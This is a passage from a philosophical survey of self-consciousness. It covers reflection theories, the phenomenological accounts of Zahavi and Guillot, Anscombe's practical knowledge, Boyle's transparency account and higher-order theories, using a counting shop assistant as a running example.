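The other argument goes back to the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who in the 1790s criticised his predecessors for explaining self-consciousness by reflection. Henrich revived it, and Konrad Cramer gave it a concise form. It concerns how the person who reflects knows that what she finds is her own:

1. To become self-conscious by reflecting on an experience, a person must grasp the experience as hers. It is not enough that it is in fact hers.
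2. To grasp it as hers, she must recognise that the one who has the experience is the one who is now reflecting on it.
3. To recognise anyone as herself, she must already know something about herself.

Reflection therefore cannot be the source of self-consciousness, because it gives a person self-consciousness only if she already has some. Cramer says the reflection theory is circular because it presupposes the knowledge it was meant to explain.

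Mach's omnibus example is enough to establish the first premise. The argument's weak point is the assumption that grasping an experience as one's own means recognising its owner. If, as Shoemaker argued, some self-knowledge involves no such recognition, a patient may be able to reflect on her pain and judge that she is in pain without first working out whose pain it is.

Ernst Tugendhat, a critic of Henrich's school, thought that this removed the whole problem. In "I know that I am counting", both uses of "I" refer to the speaker. That the knower and the counter are the same person is as trivial as A = A, so we need no prior acquaintance with herself to explain how she knows it. Zahavi replies that Tugendhat should instead explain why a person's own experiences appear to her as they appear to nobody else. He adds that if self-consciousness is knowledge of a proposition, it becomes doubtful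 whether infants have any. But Cramer had asked a different question, which was how a person knows that an experience is hers. Anyone who asks Zahavi's question already takes for-me-ness to be a real feature of experience, and so cannot use the circle as a reason to believe in it.

Schear makes a related point about the regress argument, which Zahavi sometimes applies to self-consciousness. Zahavi argues that if a second act were needed to make an experience self-conscious, that act would have to be self-conscious too. Schear agrees that this refutes a picture of reflection on which there is always a gap between a person and her experiences, so that she can always ask whether they are hers. He thinks we should give up that picture. A person who can think first-person thoughts can take up her own experience directly, by thinking "I am counting", so there is no gap to close and no need to posit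 another kind of self-consciousness that was there before the thought.

Schear seems right about what follows from the two arguments. Like Shoemaker's, they give limited support to the existence claim, but they leave open whether the assistant is already aware of herself while counting silently or becomes aware of herself only when she thinks "I am counting".

### Awareness of the experience, or of oneself as well?

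Phenomenologists hold that the assistant is aware of her counting throughout, but they disagree about whether she is also aware of *herself*. Zahavi illustrates the disagreement with the example of drinking whisky. On what he calls an egological view, the drinker is aware of the whisky, of tasting it, and of herself as the one who tastes it. On a non-egological view, she is aware only of the whisky and of tasting it.

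Sartre held a non-egological view in *The Transcendence of the Ego*, an essay of the 1930s. When he runs after a streetcar, he writes, there is consciousness of the streetcar he has to catch, but no "I". Henrich agreed at the time, because he thought of the self as what makes decisions, concentrates and begins to reflect, and a person does nothing to bring about her basic awareness. Others in Heidelberg added that if a self *has* experiences, it must be distinct from them, so awareness of an experience would not yet be awareness of oneself. Zahavi thinks they reached this conclusion only because they conceived of the self narrowly, as an agent or as an owner distinct from what she owns.

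Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, shows that loose vocabulary has hidden much of the dispute. Philosophers use "for-me-ness", "me-ness", "mineness" and "pre-reflective self-awareness" as if they were synonyms, but she gives the first three different meanings. For-me-ness is a person's awareness of her experience in a way that nobody else can be aware of it. Me-ness is her awareness of herself in having the experience. Mineness is her awareness that the experience is hers.

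Guillot argues that for-me-ness does not imply either of the others. When a table appears to someone, she is aware of the table, and the fact that it appears *to her* does not make her aware of herself as well. The same should hold when she is aware of an experience. This is easy to miss because two common phrases are ambiguous. "Self-awareness" can mean either an experience's awareness of itself or a person's awareness of herself. "First-person access" can mean access that only the person herself has, or access to that person. Guillot suggests that some psychiatric patients, who report that their thoughts or pains do not seem to be theirs, may keep for-me-ness and lose mineness. Her distinction requires only that such a case be coherent, not that it actually occur.

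The distinction explains why awareness of the experience alone may not count as first-person self-consciousness, which is awareness of oneself as oneself. On the non-egological view, the assistant's awareness of her counting is best expressed as "this counting is going on". Only she can be aware of the counting in that way, but the awareness is not about her, just as a view from a window is not a view of the window. Defenders of the non-egological view can reply that no one else's counting could ever appear to her like this, so she cannot be mistaken when she adds "I". Her awareness would then be a good basis for the thought "I am counting", but the first person would enter only with that thought, as on Ismael's account.

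Phenomenologists who want to avoid this result must explain how a person, in being aware of her experience, is also aware of herself. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood* (2018), Zahavi replies to a group of critics, granting that some of their objections reveal ambiguities in his earlier work but calling others misreadings. His main response to the problem is to redefine "self". He argues that the self, in its most basic form, is the first-personal way in which experiences appear, rather than a thing that has them. Someone who is aware of her experience in this way is therefore already aware of herself.

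Guillot accepts that the conclusion follows if the self is what Zahavi says it is, but she points out that this is a large assumption. People ordinarily say things like "I had a wonderful experience in Venice a year ago." The experience is over but the speaker still exists, so the two cannot be identical. Zahavi can answer that he identifies the self with something that stays constant through changing experiences, not with any one of them. He would still need an independent argument for this, because most philosophers take the self to be something else, such as an animal, a brain or a soul. Guillot complains that he and others argue in the wrong order, using the supposed link between for-me-ness and self-awareness to support their thin conception of the self.

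Guillot nevertheless thinks that ordinary experience probably includes all three features. When a woman strokes a cat, what she feels justifies her judgment that its fur is silky. It also seems to justify her, without further evidence, in judging that an experience is occurring, that she exists and that the experience is hers. Guillot infers that the woman must be aware in some way of the experience, of herself and of the relation between them. The inference about the self is doubtful. If "I" refers to whoever is thinking the thought, a person who thinks "I exist" cannot be wrong, whether or not she appears in her own experience of the cat.

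Barbieri (2025), in *What Is Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness an Awareness Of?*, defends the egological view without Zahavi's thin self. Barbieri grants that descriptions of experience lead to stalemate here, since people who look for themselves in their experience disagree about what they find, and argues instead from what a mental state is. A tomato's being red is just the tomato having a certain colour, not a second thing located somewhere in the tomato. Similarly, Barbieri holds, the assistant's seeing a box is the fact that she is seeing a box at a certain time, not an item inside her, as a state of her brain would be. She is a constituent of that fact. Barbieri claims that no one can be directly aware of a fact without being aware of its constituents, so if she is aware of her seeing, she is aware of herself.

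Howell objects to arguments of this type on the grounds that one can hear a cat's meow without being aware of the cat. Barbieri answers that the meow is something over and above the cat, whereas a fact is nothing over and above its constituents. One can also tell from the brightening sky that the sun is rising, without seeing the sun, but that requires inferring a cause from its effect, and awareness of one's own experience requires no inference.

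Much of the argument depends on whether mental states are facts of this kind. Barbieri admits that the case for this is indirect. It rests partly on the claim that people who believe in inner mental items have the burden of proof, and partly on doubts about whether such items, as opposed to people, could be conscious. Barbieri also assumes the ubiquity claim, that every experience includes awareness of itself, so the argument cannot help to establish it.

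Even if mental states are facts about people, the argument may not establish awareness of oneself *as* oneself. When Mach looked up in the omnibus, he was aware that a certain man was getting in. He was a constituent of that fact and saw the man clearly, yet he did not know that the man was himself. Barbieri can reply that Mach was looking at an object, and that a person's awareness of her own experience is nothing like looking. That may be true, but it is a claim about what such awareness is like, and Barbieri had turned to the nature of mental states because claims of that kind had led to stalemate.

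## The view that acting and judging include knowledge of oneself

The shop assistant is counting on purpose, and some philosophers think that knowing what she is doing is part of doing it.

The modern version of this idea comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She identifies intentional actions as those for which it makes sense to ask "Why are you doing that?" and to expect a reason. The question does not apply if the person answers "I didn't know I was doing that". A man who learns from his neighbour that he has been tapping his foot was not tapping it intentionally.

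The same action has many descriptions, and a person may know what he is doing under only some of them. In one of Anscombe's examples, a man works a pump that sends poisoned water to a house. He is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling the house's supply and poisoning the people who live there. If the pump squeaks and he has not noticed, he is also making a noise, but not intentionally.

### Knowing without observing

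Anscombe holds that the man knows he is pumping without observing himself. She took the idea of such knowledge from Wittgenstein, who applied it to how people know the position of their own limbs. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* explains that she extended it to intention. A woman opening a window does not ask herself "what are my movements bringing about?" People also know some unintentional movements in this way. Someone who jerks while falling asleep can tell without looking that she moved, but she has no reason to give for it.

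Observation often can't settle what someone is doing. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, points out that a man tapping his foot may be sending a coded message to the tenant downstairs or following some music, and an onlooker sees the same movements either way. Observation also can't turn an accident into an intentional action. *Acting as a Reason* gives the example of someone who dials a friend's number by sitting on his phone. When he hears it ringing, he learns that he is calling her, but he still isn't calling her on purpose.

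Anscombe concludes that ordinary knowledge has to fit facts that are already there, whereas an agent's "practical" knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". One of her models is a man who directs a project without seeing it and knows what his workers are building because he gave the orders. Richard Moran takes "cause" in the old sense of a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is. If the man at the pump did not know that he was refilling the water supply, he might still refill it, but not intentionally. *Practical Knowledge*, a commentary on this part of the book, argues that Anscombe also meant "cause" in the ordinary sense, so that the man's understanding helps to bring about his movements.

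Anscombe denies that an agent knows only his intention directly and has to look to find out what is really happening. "Opening the window" describes the same event whether the person who knows of it is opening the window or watching from the street. Unlike a patient's knowledge of her toothache, an agent's knowledge of herself is therefore also knowledge of the public world, and she can be wrong about it. If a man says he is refilling a cistern but the pipe has burst, he is not refilling it. Anscombe uses the example of a shopping list to argue that the mistake in such a case can lie in the performance and not in the judgement. But Ozaltun quotes John McDowell, who insists that the man has knowledge only if what he says is happening is in fact happening.

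### The carbon copier

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard counterexample. A man wants ten legible copies of a document, so he writes, pressing hard, on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets. He doubts that the marks will reach the bottom sheet. If they do, he has surely made ten copies intentionally. Yet while he was writing he did not believe that he was making ten copies, so he did not know it.

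Some of Anscombe's defenders say the copier knows something else, for instance that he is trying to make ten copies. Davidson himself accepted that an agent always knows what he is doing under some description. Kieran Setiya requires only that the copier *believe* he is doing some of the things that serve his goal, such as pressing hard. Kneer thinks these replies concede too much. Anscombe's claim was about what the agent is doing in the world, and a man who knows only that he is trying may know nothing about the copies.

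*Action and Luminosity* (2018), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, summarises a bolder reply by Michael Thompson. Anscombe's claim concerns actions in progress, so it matters whether the copier has one try or many. If he can check the bottom sheet and start again, he can know that he is making ten copies even though this attempt may fail, just as someone can know that she is baking a cake before it has risen. If he has only one try, a defender can compare him to someone who buys a lottery ticket, who does not win intentionally even if he wins. The comparison is unconvincing because the copier, unlike the ticket buyer, can improve his chances by pressing harder. An archer who hits a very distant target is a closer match, and most people would say she hit it intentionally, however much she doubted she would.

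Kneer finds the appeal to actions in progress only partly helpful. A pedestrian who turns back halfway was still crossing the street, so she could know that she was crossing it. But he denies that a swimmer who gives up after a few strokes was crossing the Channel, and while she is still swimming there is no fact yet about whether she will get across. He proposes that whether a claim to knowledge is true depends on when one assesses it. Once she lands in France, it is correct to say that she knew all along what she was doing. This lets us keep the word "knowledge", but nothing in the swimmer's situation at the time settles whether she has it.

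A more general difficulty comes from Timothy Williamson's argument that people cannot always know even whether they feel cold. As a freezing morning slowly warms up, there comes a last moment at which a woman feels cold. She cannot know at that moment that she feels cold, because a moment later she would be almost as confident of it and would be wrong. In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, Piñeros Glasscock uses this reasoning against the claim that people always know what they are intentionally doing. Beddor and Pavese reply in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity* with a version of the claim that does not assume such perfect access. *Comment on Action and Luminosity* (Blog of the APA, 2018) considers a weaker principle, that an agent is only "in a position to know" what she is doing. But under that principle, she may not actually know what she is doing.

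*Practical Knowledge* concludes that doing something intentionally does not strictly require knowing that one is doing it, and the copier seems to support this. But he still has some knowledge of what he is doing, since he can say, without checking, that he is pressing hard in order to make copies. The existence claim requires only that some first-person knowledge does not come from finding oneself among the things one observes, and the copier's knowledge of his pressing is a good candidate.

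### Kant's "I think" and Rödl's stronger claim

Kant made a comparable claim about thought in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he wrote that the "I think" must be able to accompany all his representations, since a representation it could not accompany would be "nothing for me". Drawing on Kant, Christine Korsgaard says that the human mind is essentially reflective, in that people can attend to their own mental activities and question them. But the claim that every rational creature must be able to ascribe its thoughts to itself seems too strong. Kraus, in *Pre-reflective Self-Consciousness as the Form of Reflexivity*, gives the example of a child who can judge that the sun is shining but cannot yet form a belief about her own judging.

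Kraus denies that Kant meant anything so demanding. If having a thought required the ability to think about that thought, she argues, it would also require the ability to think about the second thought, and so on. This regress is less serious than a regress of actual thoughts, because a single ability can cover endlessly many cases, as the ability to add one does. Her own reading of Kant is more persuasive than her regress argument. To judge that a grey cat is lying on a mat, someone must combine several impressions and concepts. If one person thought of the cat, another of the colour and a third of the mat, nobody would have made the judgement. "I think" expresses this unity in a single consciousness, without adding a second judgement about the person whose consciousness it is.

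The German philosopher Sebastian Rödl goes further in *Self-Consciousness* (2007), arguing that an agent's acting and her first-person knowledge that she is acting are one reality. She does not receive this knowledge from her action, as she would from an object. In *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* (2018) he says the same of judgement. To judge that the cat is on the mat is already to think oneself judging it, so knowing that one judges is not a second act. On his view, self-consciousness is therefore the *form* of judging and acting, what makes them judging and acting. It cannot be a relation to an object, because there are not two things to relate.

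Rödl's claim, if true, would settle the existence claim for every judgement. But "the cat is on the mat" and "I judge that the cat is on the mat" do not seem to be the same thought. Someone who says that the cat is in the garden contradicts the first but can accept the second. Rödl can answer that this objection treats judging as a fact about a person that anyone might report, whereas he is describing what it is to judge from the point of view of the person judging. Even so, he needs to explain the case of a child who judges that the sun is shining but has no idea of judging. Either she is self-conscious without the concept, and he needs to say how, or she does not really judge.

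### How a question about the world answers a question about oneself

In Gareth Evans's example, a woman asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war answers this question about her own mind by thinking about the world. Evans thought she could find out how things look to her in a similar way. She judges how things are around her, leaving out anything she knows from other sources, and puts "It seems to me as though" in front of the result.

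When someone judges that there will be a war, she can go on to judge that she believes there will be one, and the puzzle is why this step should work. That there will be a war does not imply that she believes it, and it is not evidence that she does, since many wars have come as a surprise. Barz writes in *The puzzle of transparency and how to solve it* that we need to understand why the step from "p" to "I believe that p" is "rationally permissible". His answer is that she has an argument available whose premise refers to the mental utterance she produces in judging that p.

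Byrne thinks the step is an inference straight from the world to the mind. He even holds that someone can come to know that she intends to go shopping by inferring it from the premise that she will. He compares mental states to perfectly transparent panes of glass, which people see through without seeing. Dorit Bar-On explains the step through language. When the woman says "I believe there will be a war", she expresses the same belief she ascribes to herself, so her statement will reliably be true. Boyle agrees that she expresses her belief, but objects that this does not explain why the step should seem reasonable *to her*. If all she had was a reliable habit of saying such things, she would be learning about her own mind by listening to herself.

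### Boyle's account

In his 2024 book *Transparency and Reflection*, Boyle uses Sartre's idea of nonpositional consciousness to explain this step. He writes in his introduction to a symposium on the book that he started from Kant's "I think" but came to believe that it describes only the reflective expression of a more basic self-awareness.

Suppose a man sees a cat and thinks "This cat is purring". He is thinking about the cat, not himself. But the word "this" marks a way of thinking of the cat that he can use only while he perceives it. If the cat leaves the room, he can still think about it, though no longer as *this* cat. So the way he thinks of the cat reflects that he perceives it, even though what he thinks about it, that it is purring, does not.

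Boyle next treats this way of thinking as a kind of awareness. He argues that the man could not tell when he was in a position to think of "this cat" unless he were at least implicitly aware of perceiving the cat. A small child can have this awareness too, since using "this" correctly does not require the concept of seeing.

In the last step, reflection, the man can think "I perceive a purring cat" if he has the concept of perceiving. Boyle says that the man learns nothing new about his situation this way. He only comes to think about something that had been present in how he was thinking, which Boyle calls a mode-to-content shift. That is why the step is reasonable even though the cat's purring alone does not support any claim about what he perceives.

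According to Boyle, intention works in the same way. "I will walk to work tomorrow" and "I will trip and break my leg tomorrow" may both turn out to be true, but a person normally thinks of the first as a decision and the second as a prediction. Suppose a woman thinks "I am going to go shopping" because she has decided to. She considered whether shopping was worth doing, not how likely it was, and she now works out when to leave for the bus. Boyle takes this to show that she understands her thought as expressing a decision. When she adds "I intend to go shopping", she puts that understanding into words.

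Belief also has its own mode. Someone who judges that there will be a war treats the question as closed, while someone who supposes it for the sake of argument leaves it open.

### Having a decision and being aware of it

Byrne accepts almost everything in this description of the shopper but denies the conclusion. Suppose her only reason for believing she will go shopping were that her husband is going to force her at gunpoint. Her belief would then have different grounds and different effects on her plans. This shows that a decision plays a distinctive role in her thinking, but not that she is aware of having made one. Byrne makes the same objection about the cat. Perhaps the man can think of "this cat" only because he perceives it, but Byrne sees no reason why he must also be aware that he perceives it.

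Byrne adds that awareness would not be enough for knowledge in any case. Someone may be aware of a pig writhing under a blanket without being in a position to know that it is a pig. If the shopper is aware of her intention only in this way, she would be guessing when she reflected on it, and if her awareness is already knowledge, she has no need to reflect.

Boyle tries to solve this problem by comparing reflection with inference. A child who knows that her shoes are in the hall or the kitchen, and finds that they are not in the hall, concludes that they are in the kitchen. She can do this without the concept of one thing following from another. But she does not just find herself with the new belief, and Boyle thinks the difference is that she could come to grasp the principle by reflecting on what she did. Byrne replies that the ability to become aware of something is not a hidden way of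 being aware of it, just as an acorn can become a tree but is in no sense a tree.

Bar-On pressed a related worry, that the less Boyle requires for implicit awareness, the less it looks like awareness of oneself. Boyle disagrees in his published reply and returns to the word "this". He argues that someone who sees a table with a mug on it in the way "this" expresses stands in the relation of seeing it, and that the word marks that relation, so the person has the awareness even without a concept of vision.

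The reply does not seem to answer Byrne's question. In a footnote to *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Roessler borrows Michael Dummett's example of a speaker who always uses "he" and "him" correctly but has never learned any grammar. Her choice of words responds to the difference between the nominative and the accusative, and she could come to recognise that difference by thinking about her own usage, without any new information about English. Everything that Boyle says about the man and the cat has a parallel here, yet it would be odd to say that she had been conscious of the nominative all along. Dummett suggests that she has an implicit grasp of the concept. The same may be true of the man, but such a grasp is closer to a skill than to an experience.

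### One subject or several

Even if the man is aware of perceiving the cat, something must entitle him to say that *he* perceives it. Hume's report that he never caught himself without a perception suggests that the man should say only that perceiving is going on. Boyle answers that the structure of experience justifies the "I", partly because seeing things as near or on the left presupposes someone they are near to or to the left of.

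Brink (2025), in *Nonpositional Consciousness and the Form of Thinking*, finds a gap in this answer. Boyle gives separate arguments that perception has a single point of view and that a person's beliefs form a single outlook. This leaves open whether the one who perceives is also the one who believes and wants, so Boyle may end up with as many subjects as there are ways of representing things. Brink's Kantian solution is that a consciousness of unity connects whatever a person thinks without being one of her thoughts, just as the theme of a play connects its scenes without being a further scene.

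Boyle welcomes the question and says that his book only began to answer it. He finds Kant's idea appealing but obscure, and he prefers to look at particular thoughts. Someone who thinks "This cat is gray" has to perceive the cat, locate it and take a question about its colour to be settled, and she does all this in one act. The thought therefore involves both a perceiver and a believer, who are the same person. This approach is promising for perception and belief but less so for wanting, since a person can judge that a cat is grey without wanting anything to do with it.

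David Barnett objects that a subject must be an object of some sort, since someone who knows that he is thinking about a cat knows that *something* is thinking about a cat. Boyle accepts the inference but replies that the number two and Hamlet are also "something", and neither is a real being that acts on others. In his view, the unity of our thinking entitles us to say "I think", but it does not present us with anything that has this unity. He admits that it would be mad to stop there, and argues separately that "I" refers to an embodied human being. He claims only that the first-person thought need not be grounded in that discovery. This version of the existence claim is more careful than Rödl's because it allows that the thinker is an object while denying that she must find one in order to think of herself.

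### Awareness, knowledge or the ability to answer

Roessler is sympathetic to Boyle but suspects that Boyle treats reflection as an extra capacity, added to an awareness that can do without it. Boyle insists that people do not discover their own beliefs. If an expert worked out her beliefs from evidence about herself, he would want to speak to "the believer herself, not just to her biographer". Roessler asks whether Boyle's implicit awareness amounts to knowing that one believes something. If it does, it requires the concept of belief, which Boyle denies. If it does not, it looks like a basis from which people find out what they believe, which is the view Boyle rejects.

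Roessler proposes that "implicitly aware" should mean "potentially reflective". Sartre's man counting his cigarettes was able to express knowledge of what he was doing without observing himself. He needed no inner basis for his answer, because his intention to count them was already guiding him and he only had to put it into words. Roessler thinks judging brings a similar ability. A competent thinker who has no evidence about a question must be able to think "I don't know", and "the question has no answer" would not be an adequate substitute. This last step is doubtful, since a child might just leave the question open and go and look.

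Roessler claims more than Schear's objection to Sartre allowed, which was only that the man could say what he was doing as soon as he needed to. People know their mother's name before anyone asks for it, whereas they may have to work out seventeen times twelve. The shop assistant's "I'm counting" is more like giving the name, because only someone who already knew what she was doing would go back to the right box after losing her place. But knowing a name is not an experience that goes on all day, and Anscombe denied that an action's being intentional is an extra feature present at the time. The action theorists therefore have a good case that the assistant knew what she was doing, but a poor case that she felt or experienced this knowledge.

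The case is also stronger for action than for perception, because a thought about what one is going to do already contains an "I". Boyle's example "I am going to go shopping" does, whereas he needs an argument to find an "I" in "This cat is purring". Roessler observes that plans have to be somebody's. Travellers with a flat tyre in a foreign country cannot decide what to do without considering who can change a wheel and who has a phone. As Byrne says, the shopper may have no concept of intention and be unaware that she has one. She would still be thinking of herself as the one who is to catch the bus, without having to pick herself out among the passengers.

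These accounts do not cover experiences in which a person neither acts nor judges, such as feeling a dull ache or hearing traffic while she is counting. Boyle makes his claim about implicit awareness only for rational animals, so it does not apply to the cat even if it is true of the man who hears the purring.

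## The view that self-consciousness always has an object

A person can have a dull ache without doing or judging anything. According to David Rosenthal's higher-order theory, she is still aware of herself whenever the ache is conscious, because she has a thought that she is in pain. She usually doesn't notice this thought.

Uriah Kriegel and Galen Strawson agree with Rosenthal that a conscious person always has herself, or her own mental state, as an object of awareness. P. F. Strawson, Gareth Evans and Quassim Cassam ask what it takes to be aware of oneself *as* oneself, and answer that a person must be able to think of herself, or must experience herself, as one thing among others. A baby with earache meets Galen Strawson's condition just by feeling the earache, but she doesn't meet P. F. Strawson's, since she presumably has no idea that other people have earaches too.

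### Unnoticed thoughts about oneself

Higher-order theorists begin, like Frankfurt, from the idea that a person is aware of all her conscious states. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, refine this idea by requiring that she be appropriately aware of herself as being in the state. If a friend tells a woman that she is jealous and she believes him, she is aware of her jealousy, but it may still be unconscious. Her awareness is appropriate, and her jealousy conscious, only if the awareness seems direct to her, not based on testimony, observation or inference.

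Rosenthal holds that this awareness is a thought. Raymont (2005), in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, quotes his definition, on which the thought must be "noninferential, nondispositional, assertoric". The person does not infer the thought, actually has it rather than being merely disposed to have it, and takes it to be true. David Armstrong and William Lycan compare the awareness to perception instead. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that people have no sense for perceiving their own minds. They add that seeing and smelling have qualities of their own, but they find no reason to think that being aware of a headache adds any quality to those of the headache.

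Rosenthal posits these thoughts to explain how conscious states differ from unconscious ones. He does not claim to find them by introspection. Because the thoughts are normally unconscious, he can also explain why awareness of pain seems so direct. The patient at the dentist's is aware of her pain but not of the thought that makes her aware of it.

Alvin Goldman asked why thinking about a pain should make it conscious when thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that a higher-order thought ascribes a state to the thinker, and nobody can be in a rock state. But a person's liver does have states, and she could truly think "I am metabolising bilirubin" without her liver becoming conscious. They answer that livers, unlike pains, do not trigger such thoughts spontaneously. This does not explain why the liver would remain unconscious if someone did have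 a spontaneous thought of this kind.

Peter Carruthers later proposed that, to be conscious, a state need only be *available* to the system people use to think about minds, because a stream of thoughts repeating every detail of what one sees would overload the mind. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that people take in less detail at a glance than they suppose, and that being disposed to see something is not the same as seeing it. A man who reads the words "your left foot" may start to feel his left foot, but that does not show he was already aware of it.

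### How the thought represents the thinker

In Rosenthal's theory, the unnoticed thought has the form "I, myself, am in such-and-such a state", so it has to represent the thinker, but without her inspecting herself. He solves this by having the thought represent as little about her as possible. Lane and Liang (2010), in *Mental ownership and higher-order thought*, report that for Rosenthal the self in these thoughts is only a "raw bearer" of the state. The thought does not include the person's name, looks or history. A deluded man who believes he is Barack Obama can still think "I am in pain" and be right that he is the one in pain.

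When someone has a conscious pain, she cannot represent it as belonging to anyone else. Rosenthal calls this the thin immunity principle. He explains it by saying that her awareness "tacitly identifies the bearer of the pain with the bearer of the awareness".

Lane and Liang find the principle arbitrary. Rosenthal allows that a higher-order thought can misdescribe the state it is about, or describe a state that does not exist. If the thought represents both a state and its owner, Lane and Liang see no reason why it could be wrong about the state but not about the owner. They believe at least one stroke patient has been wrong about the owner.

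Rosenthal's talk of tacit identification makes his position harder to defend. Shoemaker's regress argument implies that a woman who moved, even tacitly, from "the bearer of this awareness is in pain" to "I am in pain" would already need to know that she was its bearer. Rosenthal could drop the identification and rely on the rule that "I" refers to whoever thinks the thought, which ensures that her thought is about her.

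On that reading, Rosenthal's theory conflicts less with the existence claim than it first seems. The person is an object of her thought in the thin sense that the thought is about her. But the thought does not present her as something distinct from its thinker, or as something she could recognise on another occasion. She has a first-person thought without picking anyone out, as Shoemaker's followers say of someone who thinks "I have toothache".

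Rosenthal also uses these thoughts to explain why each person seems to herself to be a single subject. In *Unity of Consciousness and the Self*, he suggests that a single higher-order thought often covers several states at once. One thought might cover both the shop assistant's sight of the boxes and the feel of the pencil in her hand. Each such thought makes her conscious of herself in a way that seems immediate, and she assumes that the "I" in all of them is the same. If she then introspects, she gets the impression of a single self to which all her conscious states belong. In *Awareness and Identification of Self*, Rosenthal defends a view in the spirit of the ordinary one, on which the self she is aware of is the living creature that walks, talks, sleeps and eats.

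The theory seems to require that a baby have first-person thoughts in order to have a conscious earache. Weisberg and Rosenthal say that higher-order thoughts may sound too intellectual only because people forget that they are rarely conscious. But it is unclear whether a baby can think "I" at all, and an unconscious "I" thought is no simpler than a conscious one.

### Being aware of a state one is not in

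Suppose a woman has the higher-order thought that she is seeing red. Normally she is, but she might be seeing green or be in no visual state at all. Weisberg and Rosenthal accept that in all three cases it is, for her, like seeing red.

Critics see a contradiction in the third case. The theory defines a conscious state as one the person is aware of being in, but here the woman seems to have a conscious experience when there is no such state. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply with Gilbert Harman's example of Macbeth, who is in a perfectly good sense aware of a dagger although there is no dagger. They argue that the woman can similarly be aware of a visual state that does not exist, and that how things seem to her depends only on how she represents her own mind.

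Weisberg and Rosenthal offer change blindness as evidence that such errors happen. In these experiments, people fail to notice an obvious change in an object. It seems to them that they see its old feature, while tests show that their visual system has registered the new one. Weisberg and Rosenthal infer that the subjects misrepresent what they are seeing. But someone who rejects higher-order theory can say that the subjects consciously see the old feature, perhaps because an earlier perception persists, and register the new one unconsciously. The experiments show that conscious experience can differ from what the visual system registers, which most theorists accept anyway.

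Rosenthal and the phenomenologists still disagree about more than words, because only Rosenthal allows that our awareness of a mental state can be wrong about it. He treats the awareness as a second state, whereas Husserl and Sartre hold that there is only one, so the awareness has no separate state to be wrong about.

### One state that represents itself

Kriegel holds that self-consciousness has an object, but he tries to remove the gap between the awareness and that object. On his account, a conscious perception of a tone is a single complex state, one part of which represents the tone while another part is an awareness of the perception. If either part is missing, there is no conscious state, so the case of an awareness without a target does not arise.

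Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that he can exclude it so easily. If the awareness occurred on its own, the person would be aware of herself as hearing a tone, and Kriegel accepts that such awareness makes the difference between conscious and unconscious hearing. He can refuse to call the result a conscious state, but it would presumably seem to her that she was hearing something. If it would not seem so to her, he needs to explain what the other part contributes.

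Kriegel divides the state into parts, which avoids a puzzle for Brentano's simpler view that the whole act of hearing is its own object. An act apparently has to exist before anything can be directed at it, yet on Brentano's view the hearing is not a conscious act until it is directed at itself. The puzzle disappears if one part of the state is directed at the rest. But then that part isn't itself represented, and it is no longer obvious that the state represents *itself*.

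Gärtner (2023), in *The Functional and Embodied Nature of Pre-reflective Self-consciousness*, raises a further problem. People seem to be aware of their experiences in a peculiarly intimate way, with nothing between them and the experience. If self-representation is a physical structure in the brain, it is unclear how that structure produces this intimacy. Gärtner thinks non-relational accounts like Zahavi's describe the intimacy better but fail to explain how it fits into the natural world.

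### Galen Strawson's argument

Galen Strawson (2022), in *Self-awareness*, argues that every experience has its subject as an object, however simple the creature. He assumes for the sake of argument that there is something it is like to be a sea snail. His argument, applied to the snail, runs as follows:

1. When the snail has an experience, having that experience is a property of the snail.
2. In having this property, the snail experiences the property.
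3. To experience a property that something has at the time is to experience that thing.

It follows that the snail experiences itself. Galen Strawson adds that an object of awareness is, by definition, anything the awareness is *of*. So the snail is an object of its own awareness, even if it experiences nothing but redness.

The usual objection is to the second step. A dancer does not dance her dancing, so it is unclear why someone who experiences should also experience her experiencing. Galen Strawson replies that experience is special in this respect, and that his premise is a tautology, meaning only that experiencing is experiencing. But to experience something can mean either to undergo it or to be aware of it. A man can undergo a drop in blood pressure without being aware of it. If the snail only undergoes its property, the second step is trivial, but it follows only that the snail has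 an experience. If the snail is aware of the property, the step is not trivial, and someone who thinks the snail is aware only of the water will reject it. Galen Strawson would answer that the two senses coincide here, since an experience exists only by being felt. That may be so, but the regress argument also needed this assumption, and his argument gives no new reason for it.

The self he finds everywhere is nothing over and above the experience, and may last no longer than the experience does. The snail does not apprehend itself as itself, or the experience as its own. He thinks it would be a mistake to require this, because a mirror reflects things without being aware that it does. So by the standard of Mach's omnibus example, the snail's self-awareness is not first-person self-consciousness.

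### How much of this is a dispute about words?

Galen Strawson suspects that most of the quarrel is terminological, and he is probably right about his disagreement with Zahavi. Both hold that all experience involves self-awareness without reflection, and that this self-awareness requires neither the concept "I" nor a second mental act. Galen Strawson identifies the most basic self with this self-awareness, and Zahavi identifies it with the first-personal way in which experiences appear. When Galen Strawson says that the subject is an object, he means that the awareness is awareness *of* the subject. When Zahavi denies it, he means that the subject does not confront itself as something else.

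Kriegel's view is harder to classify. Because he admits that awareness of one's own experience is unusual, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether it differs much from awareness without an object. The two views may describe what it is like to hear a tone in the same way. But even if Kriegel and Zahavi agreed on every detail of the shop assistant's experience, they could still disagree about how to explain consciousness. Kriegel wants to explain it by representation, which also occurs in unconscious states and which scientists can study, whereas Zahavi thinks any such explanation leaves out what it was meant to explain.

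### P. F. Strawson and Evans on being one person among others

In *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson asked how anyone can ascribe experiences to a subject at all, and argued that a person can ascribe them to herself only if she is prepared to ascribe them to others. Suppose someone could apply "in pain" only to herself and could make no sense of anyone else being in pain. Then "I am in pain" would mean no more to her than "there is pain". For the "I" to add anything, she must understand "in pain" as true of some individuals and not of others.

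P. F. Strawson argues that someone who ascribes mental states to herself must be able to tell other subjects apart, which she could not do if they were pure minds. He concludes that the concept of a person is more basic than the concept of a mind. A person is a single thing that can both weigh ten stone and feel depressed. "Depressed" must mean the same whether she feels it herself or sees it in someone else's slumped shoulders, although she relies on observation only for the other person.

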